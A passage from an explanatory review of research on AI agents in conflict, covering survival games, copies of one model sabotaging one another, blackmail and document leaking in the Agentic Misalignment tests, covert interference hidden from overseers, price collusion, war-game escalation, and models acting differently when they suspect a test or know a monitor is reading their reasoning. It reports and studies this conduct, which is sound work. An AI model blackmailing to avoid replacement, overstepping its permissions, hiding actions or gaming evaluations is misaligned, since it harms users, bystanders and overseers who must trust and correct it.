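| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The sharing column is for the version that did not mention a game. All eight models faced the same shortage, so the shortage alone was not enough to make a model attack. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" changed the behaviour of two of them. But every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six runs of each kind. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

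Masumori and Ikegami think models acquire survival instincts from human writing, and that larger models are more aggressive. Their results hardly support the second claim, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions told each agent that it would die without energy and could kill others to get it, which may have prompted some of the violence. But milder wording, without the word "kill", gave similar results in preliminary trials.

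In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o did so every time when the path was safe, but in only a third of runs when the path crossed poison that the instructions called deadly. This could be self-preservation, but the agent might also have concluded that it couldn't deliver the treasure if it died on the way. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison every time.

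Agents can ruin a shared resource without being able to attack anyone. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had language models share resources such as a lake of fish. Most models used up the resource, and even the best one avoided this in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents managed the resource better when they could talk to one another.

### Copies with incompatible orders

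In Anthropic's 2026 study, researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, so only one could get what it wanted. At first, none knew about the others. Nobody had told them to compete or threatened to shut them down. Anthropic based the test on something it had seen in real use.

All the models that Anthropic tested soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the computer and disguised their own software. These acts were hostile, but only as a means of finishing the job. Even identical copies fought each other, although Hendrycks expected kinship among AI systems to make them favour each other.

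How the fight ended depended heavily on the model. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the fight never ended. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents typically made peace after realising that the others were following different orders and meant them no harm. Many then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

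In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers gave way. In Fearon's terms, the contest showed who was stronger, as a war might have, but destroyed almost nothing. One agent, however, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers also abandoned what their users had asked for, so avoiding conflict did not necessarily serve those users.

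Truces were common, but Mythos models often used force first, locking the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that greater ability lets a model use force more quickly and does not necessarily make it better at cooperating. The experiment does not show how much of the fighting came from the incompatible orders and how much from misunderstanding. Telling some groups at the start that the orders conflicted would have helped separate the two.

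Models have also found peaceful ways to share work. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of up to 80 agents worked together to build a computer game, though all the games were bad. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided clashes by keeping to their own files, much as MacArthur's warblers kept to their own parts of a tree. Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still combined most of their changes.

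Agents with a common goal sometimes did well together. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents were about equally efficient. The agents in the group divided the work by specialising, and one agent's discovery did not stop another from finding something else.

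### Models that face replacement

An AI model also competes with a newer model that would replace it, because only one of them can have the job. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested how 16 models responded to the threat of replacement. Each model played Alex, an AI that handled a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace Alex that afternoon and was having an affair. Other emails suggested that reasoning with him or appealing to his colleagues would fail.

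Anthropic varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether its assigned goal, such as serving American interests, conflicted with the company's new plans. Anthropic also tested a conflict of goals without any threat, in a separate scenario where Alex had a chance to leak secret documents to a rival firm. Each model had 100 runs of each kind.

| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking documents, with conflicting goals only |
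|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When Alex faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked documents, in a single run. The emails revealed the affair in these runs too, so the opportunity for blackmail was not enough by itself to cause blackmail.

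The middle column comes closest to isolating competition for the job. In that version, emails described the new model as having the same goals and simply performing better. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in most runs, while GPT-4.1 never did. Some models doubted that the new system shared their goals, so this version did not entirely remove the conflict of goals. GPT-4.1's leaks show that a model can act against its employer to serve an assigned goal without any threat to itself. But leaking and blackmail are different offences, so the last column does not show which motive was stronger.

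The models' instructions also affected their behavior. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose secrets, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%. In the test with conflicting goals but no threat, Opus 4 leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. In a more far-fetched version, a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency call. Seven of ten models cancelled it in more than half of their runs, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did.

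These percentages cannot predict how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, because Anthropic repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two of its own models misbehave and deliberately removed the harmless options. It found that models generally preferred ethical methods when they had them. In 2025, it knew of no such blackmail in real use.

Later Claude models do much better on these tests. Claw Times reports that Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in early experiments, partly by training Claude on descriptions of its intended character and stories about AI systems that behave well. Further training produced a perfect score. This fits Anthropic's explanation, reported by The Jerusalem Post, that models learned the behaviour from stories about AI systems that deceive people and resist shutdown. But training can improve results on one kind of test without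 fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on similar scenarios, but in unfamiliar scenarios it misbehaved much more often than later models.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new failures. In one scenario, an AI was helping with an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to describe its own state. The AI's earlier messages included objections to this, which the project leader had overruled. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once. The other ten models never hid their interference, but interfered openly in 70 of their 200 runs.

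In this scenario, the AI had no rival and nobody threatened to replace it. It opposed what people wanted to do to another model, and its assigned role included a written history of objecting. An AI can therefore come into conflict with users without any competition. The researchers had used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to revise the scenario, so the results cannot fairly rank the models.

Lynch and colleagues also cite a case outside the laboratory. An AI agent known as MJ Rathbun offered some code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It used hostility as a means to an end, even though the contribution was minor.

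### Markets and international crises

Customers can suffer when AI systems in a market compete too little. In one game in Anthropic's 2026 study, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even with no way to talk, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The sellers cooperated at the buyers' expense without any hostility toward them.

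Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported similar behaviour in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-4 agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered those prices.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to compete for simulated customers and voters. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful. This supports part of Hendrycks's prediction that competition will select for selfish AI. But training a model to please an audience might make it less honest even without a rival.

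Simulated wars have produced the most violent results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts at times, even when the game began without a crisis. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models safer and better at following instructions, so competition alone did not determine how violent a model became.

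In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it had a deadline. In Salib and Goldstein's model of trade, peace also depends on there being no fixed end.

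Some of the aggression that language models show in war games may come from the game itself. A war game puts players in a hostile role before the first move by giving them enemies and weapons, and a model may treat the result as a score. People also take risks in games that they might avoid in a real war. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with teams of national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions.

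### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks the situation is not real. In the 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. Its suspicion may not explain the whole difference, since something else in its reasoning could have affected both its conclusion and its actions.

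Researchers working on a method to reduce deception edited what models wrote as they reasoned, to test whether recognising a test changes how they behave. According to The Decoder, covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they added such remarks. Tests can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in ordinary use.

The problem has grown as models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published a report on it in December 2026. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

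*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure meant to distinguish between a model considering that it might be in a test and acting on that possibility. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that a belief about being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is not a share of the 96%, because the two figures come from different tests. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse.

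In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's security tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. They found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said that nothing was real.

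Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. A Mythos 5 agent might have offered a truce because it suspected someone was watching. The blackmail scenarios have been public since 2025, so newer models may recognise them as tests.

Researchers often judge a model's motives by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less of their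 reasoning when they know a monitor is reading it.
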